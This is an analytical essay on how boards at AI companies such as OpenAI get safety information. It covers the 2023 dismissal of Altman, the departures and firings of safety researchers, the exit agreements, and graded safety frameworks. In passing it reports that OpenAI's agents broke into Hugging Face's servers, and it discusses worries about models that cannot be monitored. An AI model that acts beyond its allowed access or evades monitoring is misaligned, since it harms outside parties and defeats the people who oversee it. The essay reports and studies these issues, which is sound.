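Under cross-examination at the trial, Altman refused to concede that the board had dismissed him for lying and attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice's report from the courtroom (2026). Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told him that people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. Altman replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

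Miscommunication is hard to rule out for any single episode. A launch can look minor beforehand, a busy executive can muddle a list of approvals, a partner company can run a test on its own initiative, and two people can remember a conversation with a lawyer differently. Toner said in her interview that the directors did nothing for so long because Altman always had an innocuous-sounding explanation. Farrow and Marantz, who saw the internal documents against him, found no single piece of conclusive evidence in them. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

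Many incidents can together make a strong case, but its strength depends heavily on where the board's stories came from. Suppose a director thinks the odds are nine to one that the chief executive is honest, then learns of five incidents, each twice as likely if he is dishonest. If the incidents are independent, the probability that he is dishonest rises to about 78% (odds of 32 to 9). But if all five stories come from one colleague who has misjudged him, they may deserve no more weight than a single incident, which would put the probability at about 18%.

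### How the evidence reached the directors

Sutskever testified in his deposition that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened in 2023 after several directors had left. He then confided in Toner, who called this a starting point for the decision, and he talked with the other independent directors. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots.

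Sutskever responded with a memo that opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He confirmed at the trial that he had written it. The document he was shown in the deposition was 52 pages long, while *The New Yorker* counted about seventy pages of internal messages. A separate memo he wrote about Brockman may explain the difference, since thezvi describes the seventy pages as a case against both Altman and Brockman.

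Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, in a self-deleting email because he feared a leak. He testified that if Altman had known about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, showed that many of the memo's claims did too, and that Sutskever had checked very few of them. The memo said, for example, that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he once ran, for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. Murati was also his source for a claim about Brockman's departure from an earlier employer, and he did not ask Brockman about it. When Eddy asked why not, Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him and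 that he had fully believed what Murati told him.

Sutskever had even less evidence for the memo's accusation that Altman had lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about sending GPT-4 Turbo through the DSB. He had not spoken to Kwon, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB. He said he had thought at the time that he knew whether Altman supported or opposed a review, but realised in hindsight that he had not known. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

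The memo named several people the directors might want to talk to. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed up with them, and he recalled no discussion among the directors about doing so. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

These admissions weaken the memo much more than they do the overall case against Altman. Toner and McCauley's accounts of learning about ChatGPT from social media, and of an employee bringing up India in a corridor, did not depend on Murati. Murati has also since sworn to some of her claims, including the one about the lawyers and the DSB. She testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the complete opposite to another, and that he was at times deceptive with her. McCauley said that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and that senior leaders had been bringing them their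 own concerns.

Still, the directors made a major decision based partly on claims that nobody had checked. Their secrecy helps explain why. Anyone they interviewed might have told Altman, and Sutskever was convinced that Altman would then stop the process, so checking the evidence could have ended the inquiry. A board with its own regular access to technical staff and safety records would face less of this risk, because asking the DSB for its minutes would be routine and would not alert anybody.

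Economic models of boards mostly assume that the chief executive alone decides what the directors learn. At OpenAI, other executives also had the facts and some reason to share them, but they did so late, through a single private channel, and only once Sutskever judged that the board might act. An insider who expects the directors to side with the chief executive has little reason to risk a career by speaking up, so the board's independence affected how much it heard as well as what it did afterwards.

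Directors can also withhold information. Zilis and Musk had agreed to keep confidential that he was the father of her children, and she told Altman and Brockman only in July 2022, when a news outlet was about to publish the story. The board considered the matter and let her stay. Years earlier, before joining the board, she had asked Musk whether she should stay close to OpenAI's founders "to keep information flowing" to him. She testified that once she was on the board, she did not discuss its work with him. A chief executive who suspects that a director has divided loyalties has a good reason to share less, but that hardly explains why Toner and McCauley learned about ChatGPT from Twitter.

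### What the board did not tell everybody else

On the day OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, it became the party with information that others lacked. In its public statement, the board accused him of not being "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Fortune (2023) called the charge somewhat cryptic the next day. According to Quartz (2026), Altman testified that he was completely blindsided and that the directors told him little more than the same claim.

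Although the board had made Murati interim chief executive and her screenshots filled much of the memo, she testified that she wanted Altman to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". The directors seem to have learned too late that someone can complain about a manager without wanting the board to dismiss him.

The directors also misjudged the staff. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, but they threatened to resign, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. According to an account quoted by Slashdot, there was "a lack of clarity from the board about their reasons", and some employees feared losing the chance to sell shares worth millions of dollars. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling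 staff to say there had been "an evil coup".

The executives told the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman, which would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. She had a point in principle, since OpenAI was a charity meant to benefit humanity and not to preserve itself, but it was a hard argument to make to people who had just lost their chief executive and did not know why. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was very unhappy with the idea, and the talks soon ended over practical obstacles.

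Economists' models of how managers disclose information describe the board's position well. Employees could not verify the statement "not consistently candid", and most of them hardly knew the directors who made it. The board had verifiable evidence, the screenshots, but did not show it. In Milgrom's model, a sceptical listener assumes that hidden evidence is weak, and many employees seem to have drawn roughly that conclusion. But Hagey reported that the directors stayed silent because they did not want to expose Murati as their source. The staff could not tell whether the board was protecting an informant or had nothing to show, which is the same ambiguity as in Dye's model.

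Sutskever then changed sides and signed a letter calling for Altman's reinstatement. He later testified that he did it to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman testified that he had been angry and hurt and at first did not want to return. One of his main conditions was that the old board be replaced by a stable one that "would work with me". The two sides agreed on his return the following Tuesday. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board and D'Angelo stayed.

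### The WilmerHale review

The new board formed a special committee of two directors, Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, which hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI released in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between Altman and the old board, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. OpenAI said the firm also found that the old board had acted within its discretion but in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

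Toner's account partly matches this. She said in her interview that no technical breakthrough had frightened the directors, and that they acted because they could no longer believe what Altman told them. But trust and safety are hard to separate here, because three of the five episodes concern the DSB, which was responsible for reviewing the safety of models. Toner testified that Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. A director who does not trust the chief executive's account of a safety review has no concern about a particular product only because she has no sound basis for judging any of them.

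There is no written report to compare with the summary. According to *The New Yorker*, directors received the findings in oral briefings. Altman told the magazine that he believed all the directors who joined after his return had received one. An unnamed person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". Some board members told the magazine that questions about the review's integrity could lead to another investigation. thezvi calls the inquiry "mostly fake" and interprets the *New Yorker* account as showing a narrow search for crimes, meant to let everybody get back to work. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence but was too removed from the process to judge its integrity.

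Anyone who joins OpenAI's board now can read sworn testimony about what went wrong in 2023, but apparently can't read the findings of WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated for the board. Because the firm briefed the board orally, later directors have to rely on the memory of those who heard the briefing. WilmerHale may have done careful work, and a law firm can have good reasons for not writing everything down, since an opponent in a lawsuit may later demand the document.

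### Whether the board lacked information or power

By November 2023 the four directors knew enough to convince themselves that Altman should be dismissed, and they used their legal right to dismiss him. The decision was reversed because employees and Microsoft were prepared to leave with him. On this reading, the board lacked the power to make its decision last, and better reports would not have changed that.

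Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority does not fully explain this case. In their model, directors who know the facts can impose their own choice. OpenAI's directors made their choice but could not enforce it, because their chief executive could take most of the organisation with him if they overruled him. His real authority came partly from the loyalty of the staff and from an investor able to employ all of them.

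A lack of information left the board weaker than it needed to be. The directors learned of most of the episodes late and by accident, on Twitter, from an employee in a corridor or at a dinner party. Much of their written evidence was second-hand, and they could not publish it without exposing a colleague. If they had held the DSB's own list of models and approvals, they could have shown it to Murati, Microsoft and the staff without betraying anybody, and each could have checked it. Perhaps the employees would still have sided with Altman, since many had a lot of money at stake, but the directors never tested this because they never published their evidence.

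Regular information would also have let the old board use smaller powers than dismissing a popular chief executive, which is about the hardest thing a board can do. Holding back GPT-4 Turbo until somebody produced the record of its safety review would have been much easier to defend, and staff would have had little reason to resign over it. The board seems to have gone from years of accepting explanations to dismissal with very little in between. Toner had already shown with the GPT-4 features that requesting documents could work.

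Altman's return also gave OpenAI executives a reason not to take evidence such as screenshots to future directors. The last board to act on such evidence was gone within a week, and Altman had made its departure a condition of coming back. Both of the executives behind the memo left the company in 2024, though neither has blamed that on the memo, and Sutskever testified that he left because he had a new vision that suited a new company better.

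## What safety staff said when they left or were dismissed

Several safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, the same year as Sutskever and Murati, and publicly explained why. Others have since left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Their statements are among the few public accounts of these companies from people who studied the dangers of the models. Not all of the statements concern information, though the press tends to report them all as safety complaints.

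Some staff said they lacked the computing power, time or colleagues to find things out. Some could not see how their company made decisions, and some did not feel free to say what they knew. Others, such as a researcher who resigned over advertising in ChatGPT, understood what their company was doing and thought it was wrong. That can be a serious charge, but it does not point to an information gap.

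| Person | Company and date | What the person said was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner (dismissed) | OpenAI, April 2024 | Freedom to warn directors |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Trust in the leaders; freedom to criticise them |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Computing power; priority for safety |
| Gretchen Krueger | OpenAI, May 2024 | Sight of decisions |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 | Freedom to publish |
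| Rosie Campbell | OpenAI, 2024 | A team; a research culture |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | Agreement with strategy |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Actions that matched stated values |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Agreement with safety practices |
| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (dismissed) | OpenAI, autumn 2026 | Clear rules; freedom to work with outsiders |
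| David Robinson | OpenAI, October 2026 | Time and expertise; agreement with strategy |

### Computing power and time

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his researchers had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and Fortune (2024) reported his complaint that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

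The shortage matters because the team's experiments were meant to show whether methods for controlling today's models would work on much stronger ones. If the team lacked the resources to run an experiment, there was no result for anybody to pass on or withhold. In Pei's model, a manager reports everything she knows but chooses to learn little. Denying a research team resources would likewise leave the board with little information, whether or not anybody intended it.

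It is harder to say how far OpenAI fell short. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never got the computing power it had been promised, and Farrow and Marantz later put its actual share at 1 to 2%. That figure may not be comparable to the promised 20%, because OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of what it might own later.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power when it made the pledge. The pledge was then worth 20 units, or 5 a year over four years. If the company used 300 units in the following year, 5 units would be 1.7% of that, so a team with 1 to 2% would have received roughly what it was due under the pledge's wording. But if the researchers understood the pledge as a fifth of all computing power, they would have expected 60 units that year and received 3 to 6. The figures of 100 and 300 are invented, but in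 a case like this both sides could sincerely believe they were right.

The matter was easier to check than most safety questions, because computer clusters keep logs of who used them and for how long. A director could have settled it with one request for those logs.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who took on alignment work after Leike left, gave a different account when he resigned in August 2024. He wrote that a lack of support for alignment research was not why he was leaving, and that the company's leaders had been very committed to investing in it. Both men went to Anthropic, so a wish to please a new employer is unlikely to explain their disagreement. OpenAI may have increased its support after Leike complained publicly, or Schulman may have found it easier to get what he asked for because he was a founder.

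In an October 2026 essay for *The Atlantic*, David Robinson argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing models and fixing problems afterwards "guarantees periodic failures". He had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of the essay, adds that he led the drafting of the company's current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for twelve model launches. Robinson wrote that staff were so busy sprinting that they rarely had a chance to consider major changes. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there with practical experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

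Much of this is disagreement with strategy. But Robinson also wanted companies, before building much stronger systems, to develop new science for ensuring that models behave safely when nobody is watching. If he is right that this science does not yet exist, directors could not learn what they most need to know from even a fully candid safety report. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

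After three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson counted himself "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". OpenAI has hired quickly, so most of its staff would be new even if nobody had left. Still, few people there now remember how it reviewed the original GPT-4, so a new director would have few people to ask whether testing has become more or less thorough.

### The teams that OpenAI closed

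| Team | Its work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Methods for controlling AI more capable than people | OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after ten months |
| AGI Readiness | Whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI | OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Explaining and promoting OpenAI's mission | OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026, after sixteen months |
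| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks and designing safeguards | Disputed: the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026, and OpenAI denies this |

OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A team's work can continue after the team closes. The AGI Readiness staff moved to other departments, and *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a blogger's history of the company, notes that Joshua Achiam, the head of Mission Alignment, moved to a newly created post.

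Rosie Campbell, who worked on AGI Readiness at OpenAI and left after the company disbanded the team, testified at the Musk trial in 2026 about how OpenAI had changed. Piedmont Exedra reported that the team was especially worried about a few companies gaining disproportionate power. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* quotes her recollection that when she joined, it was "common for people to talk about AGI and safety issues", and that OpenAI later became more like "a product-focused organization".

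Under cross-examination, Campbell conceded that OpenAI probably needed a lot of money to build AGI. A company that needs money has to sell something, so a turn towards products does not by itself show that OpenAI neglected safety. She maintained that building a superintelligent model without the right safety measures would not fit the mission she had signed up for. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, and her description of OpenAI's culture is hard to check. But if people did stop talking about safety, directors also lost an informal source of information. McCauley learned about the Indian test only because an employee mentioned it in a corridor.

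The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team is largely about what counts as disbanding it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed the *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had divided the team's work among senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Nobody seems to have lost a job. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin admitted that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, but pointed out that OpenAI and the *Financial Times* agree that the work is divided by subject.

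Constantin's original article argued that no single team now has a complete view. That could matter if a model scores just below the danger thresholds for both hacking and improving itself. Two specialists might each report a pass, although a model that is good at both is more worrying than either result suggests. According to OpenAI, Jain would be the person to notice this. One person with an overview may do this better than a committee, but the directors then depend on what she has time to read.

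CNN reported in January 2026 that several members of xAI's already small safety staff had left within weeks. In February, *The Verge* quoted a former employee who called safety at the company "a dead org". The former employee was anonymous and may have had a grudge. If the description is accurate, though, the main problem for SpaceX's directors is that few people at xAI are producing safety findings.

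### The exit agreements

Until May 2024, most people who left OpenAI had a financial reason not to criticise it. That month, Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to disparage it or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned, which for many was worth millions of dollars.

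Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. *The New York Times* reported that he was prepared to give up equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. According to *OpenAI 2024-2025*, he said publicly that he no longer trusted the company's leaders to handle AGI responsibly.

That was a judgement about people and revealed no hidden fact. But Kokotajlo had not signed away his freedom to speak, and he also told the newspaper about Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India. If he had signed, the public might not have heard about the test until the trial.

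Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed by the equity clause, had not known about it, and had never used it to take anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and had his signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely, in which case he was poorly informed about how his company was treating its staff. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises.

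This complaint has the best evidence of any in this group, because Piper obtained the documents and OpenAI conceded the main point. The agreements also make earlier silence hard to interpret, because someone who left OpenAI in 2022 and never criticised it may have been content or may have signed one.

Ordinary company rules can also restrict what researchers say. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned in October 2024 because he thought his research would be "more impactful externally". He said the company's limits on what he could publish had become too much, though he accepted that a company needs some. Geoffrey Hinton, who was not a member of a safety team, left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, which he said had acted very responsibly. Neither man accused his employer of hiding a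 particular danger, but both expected to speak more freely from outside, which suggests that a director who reads only what staff publish will miss some of what they think.

### Decisions that staff could not see

Fewer people have complained publicly that they could not see how decisions were made. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in May 2024, wrote that the company needed to improve its decision-making, accountability, transparency and documentation. She gave no example, so it is unclear which decisions she meant.

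In November 2020 Google managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper about the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She asked who had reviewed the paper and what they had objected to, and said she would plan her departure if the company would not tell her. In early December Google said it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said it had fired her. Google argued that the paper ignored relevant research. That criticism may have been fair, but Gebru could not answer the objections without knowing who had made them.

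### A memo to the directors

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, said the company's HR department gave him a formal warning for sharing a security memo with some of the directors. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written the memo in 2023 and that it called OpenAI's protection against foreign spies badly inadequate. He said he shared it after a serious security incident and that management was unhappy he had done so.

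In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*, notes that Aschenbrenner explained he had shared a safety document with outside researchers. He told Patel that he had removed anything sensitive from the document, and that OpenAI had called the memo a major reason for dismissing him instead of warning him again. OpenAI told *The New York Times* that the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal, and that it had already told the board about the incident.

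If Aschenbrenner is right, OpenAI penalised an employee for giving directors information that management had not chosen to give them. Penalising staff for this would directly limit what the board knows. But it is his word against the company's, and he was defending his reputation after being dismissed for leaking. The written warning would probably settle part of the question, since it should give OpenAI's reasons for issuing it.

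### The dismissals of autumn 2026

*The Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff. Tomek Korbak studied whether people can monitor models by reading their chain of thought, and had helped write the company's safety strategy. Mikita Balesni tested models for behaviour their developers did not intend. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, co-led the work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

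Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident in which its agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to examine the incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

OpenAI first said it had parted ways with three people for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". It later alleged a pattern of misconduct. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that by 9 October the company had still not disclosed its specific reasons or linked the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. That day OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

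The three researchers gave their own accounts on social media and in an open letter, published on 8 October:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this to the executive within minutes.
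- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had checked with his managers. He believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

These accounts can be read as consistent with OpenAI's first statement, since "accessing" sensitive information could refer to Wang and "handling" it to Korbak and Balesni. Nobody denies that Wang opened the email or that Korbak and Balesni shared material with outsiders. The two sides disagree about whether the three had permission. OpenAI says that they broke clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Korbak and colleagues reply that OpenAI was still working out its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation,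 and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. A dated copy of the policies and Korbak's messages to METR would do much to show who is right.

It is also unclear what the researchers shared and with whom. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, OpenAI had an ordinary security reason to object, however good the researchers' intentions were. Lawyers or a personnel department would also usually advise a company not to publish details about former employees, so OpenAI's silence is weak evidence that it has something to hide.

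On 1 September, The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that raised concerns about monitoring. Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they were its source, and argue that the article damaged their attempts to get companies to limit models that people cannot monitor. They also mention allegations inside OpenAI about the sharing of a "board-level memo". They say that nobody at the company raised these allegations with them, so they could not answer them.

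Some evidence supports OpenAI's claim that it did not dismiss the researchers for their opinions. They quote Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, as saying publicly that the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought is "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", which was one of their own main worries. If OpenAI had wanted to suppress the subject, it would probably have started with his statements. Balesni also wrote that he had discussed his work with directors and senior executives, and understood that senior people supported it.

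Even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing them, the way it did so could discourage other staff. Korbak said that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Wang said that remaining staff could be next, "without being told why", if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

A small change in the perceived risk of dismissal can have a large effect on whether staff raise concerns. Suppose a researcher would lose $2 million in unearned equity if OpenAI dismissed her. If she thinks raising a concern carries a 0.1% risk of dismissal, her expected loss is $2,000. If unexplained dismissals lead her to put the risk at 2%, her expected loss rises to $40,000. She may still report an imminent disaster, but perhaps not an odd result that probably means nothing, even though a board would want to hear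 about some of those results. Clear written rules would lower the perceived risk for staff who follow them and still let OpenAI punish real leaks.

The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council because these bodies are responsible for overseeing safety. They asked OpenAI to avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor, publicly reaffirm that staff can raise concerns inside and outside the company, and keep its promise to place outside safety auditors within the company. They also asked it to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

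The committee's directors could find out what happened more easily than journalists, since they could ask for the investigation file. They also had their own reasons to look, because Balesni's conversations with directors were a form of direct contact between technical staff and the board that barely existed in 2023, and the next researcher a director approaches will know how Balesni's employment ended. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the policy group LawAI, withheld judgement on the dismissals because he did not know what the researchers had shared, but he doubted that any law protected disclosures to private safety organisations.

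### Staff who disagree with strategy

Zoë Hitzig, who had helped shape OpenAI's pricing and early safety policies, resigned in February 2026 over its decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, had announced his resignation two days earlier. In his letter, quoted in *The Safety Exodus*, he warned that the world was in peril from AI and much else, and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to "truly let our values govern our actions". He took pride in his recent work on mechanisms for internal transparency, and did not claim that Anthropic had hidden anything.

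Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly attacked its safety practices, and several people still working there endorsed the criticism, according to Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and not on a safety team. As Curi describes it, the complaint was about how Anthropic behaves, not about facts that managers kept from Coxon or the board. The colleagues' support suggests that staff at Anthropic felt able to disagree in public, at least on that occasion.

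Staff can also change a company's strategy without leaving. According to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, Greg Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation. Some OpenAI researchers openly criticised the fund, and Brockman dropped his plan to give another $25 million. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, reconstructed the internal argument for Semafor from Slack messages. Lovely's account begins on 1 June, when Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed a blog post for employees on the company's views about AI policy and politics.

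Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. A spokesperson agreed that there was much internal debate but said that the rapid progress of OpenAI's own technology drove its policy. These explanations could both be true. Sources close to the companies gave Curi a third explanation, that executives were adapting to a political backlash against AI.

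The best researchers have this influence because they are scarce. Curi reports pay packages of hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers, and an OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must take safety seriously to keep them. OpenAI's board gave way in 2023 under the threat of losing staff, and a milder version of that threat restrained the company's president in 2026.

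It is much less clear that this influence leaves directors better informed. Brockman's support for the fund was public, so his critics could object to it without inside information. Staff cannot revolt on Slack over a test result that only four people have seen, and those four may be junior people whom OpenAI could replace.

The Pacing the Frontier petition also gives directors more evidence of opinion than of facts. Curi counts more than 1,000 supporters, among them employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394. The signatures show that many people who work with the models every day worry about the speed of development, and a director should want to know why. But somebody can sign because of a worrying experiment, a general argument or a friend's request, and the total does not separate these reasons.

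### How far to trust people who leave

Counting the departing staff who criticize a company is a poor way to measure how much staff know and cannot say. Suppose 100 people leave a company and 20 of them are unhappy about safety. If one in five of those 20 publishes a critical statement, and one in a hundred of the others publishes a favorable one, the public will read four complaints and about one favorable statement. Readers might conclude that most of those who left were unhappy about safety, although 80 of the 100 were not.

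Now suppose that the same company makes departing staff choose between speaking out and keeping their equity, and only one in fifty of the unhappy ones speaks out. The expected number of complaints falls from four to less than one, though nothing about safety has changed. A company with many public critics may therefore treat safety worse than its rivals, or it may allow more criticism.

Former staff also have interests that could make their criticism harsher or milder. Leike joined a competitor, and Aschenbrenner and the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 had reputations to defend. A dramatic resignation can help someone sell a book or raise money for a new organisation. But people who keep their shares lose money if their criticism hurts the company, and researchers who may need a job at another AI company have reason to be polite. Kokotajlo's statement deserves some extra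 weight because he expected it to cost him most of his wealth. This shows that he was sincere, but he could still have been wrong about whether Altman and his colleagues would handle AGI responsibly.

The content of a statement is a better guide to its value as evidence than its tone, because outsiders can check specific claims. Kokotajlo named a model, a company and a missing approval in his claim about India, so reporters could ask Microsoft about it, and the company eventually confirmed it. Piper could check the claims about exit agreements against documents. Sharma's remark about values and Campbell's impression that people talked less about safety can't be checked this way, even if both were honest.

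Confidentiality makes specific statements rarer. A researcher who knows of an alarming test result usually cannot publish it without breaking an agreement and perhaps helping an attacker, so she may write in general terms about culture and priorities. A vague complaint can therefore come from someone who knows nothing in particular or someone who knows a great deal. The public cannot tell which, but a director authorized to hear confidential details could ask her.

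## What company frameworks, court rulings and laws say a board must be told

Former staff have described what directors were not told, but seldom whether anyone had a duty to tell them. Such a duty can come from the company's own safety framework, the corporate law of the state where the company is registered, or one of the few statutes on frontier AI. As of December 2026, all three offer some support to a director who wants safety information, but they specify very little about what a report must contain, and management nearly always writes the report.

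### Grades for twelve published frameworks

Twelve companies have published safety frameworks to keep a promise they made around the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, the Emirati company G42, the Korean company Naver, and two smaller developers, Cohere and Magic. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve frameworks for the nonprofit SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

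The researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it never mentions the practice, 25% if it covers the practice partially with few details, and 75% if it gives substantial detail with minor gaps. A commitment worded as "we may" scores lower than one worded as "we will". One researcher scored the governance criteria first, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

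Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. The researchers deliberately set the standard above current practice, so low totals are not surprising. On governance alone, Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. A company that copied the best governance provision from each of the twelve frameworks would score 75%. Companies can therefore make better governance commitments without waiting for new science, because most of the provisions they need are already in at least one framework.

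OpenAI and Anthropic each scored 75% for reporting risks upwards, Amazon and G42 50%, Naver 10%, and xAI and Cohere 0%. The criterion counts reports to senior managers as well as to the board, so a high score does not necessarily mean that a company informs its board. OpenAI was scored on reports to an internal advisory group, Amazon on reports to a senior vice president, the chief security officer and lawyers, and G42 on reports to two management bodies. Of the four companies that scored 50% or more, only Anthropic had promised to send such reports to its directors.

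Naver has the oddest combination of scores, with 90% for board oversight, because its board or risk committee makes the final decision, and 10% for telling anybody senior about the risks. Its framework gives directors what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, but hardly any of the information they would need to have real authority.

Few companies promised that anyone would challenge management. On this measure, OpenAI, G42 and Nvidia scored 50%, Anthropic and Meta 25%, and the other seven 10% or less. OpenAI lost marks because its leaders can decide without the advisory group. For commitments on staff speaking up, Anthropic and G42 scored 90%, and Microsoft and xAI 75%. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework contains no promise against retaliation. It does refer staff to a separate policy on raising concerns, which the researchers did not grade.

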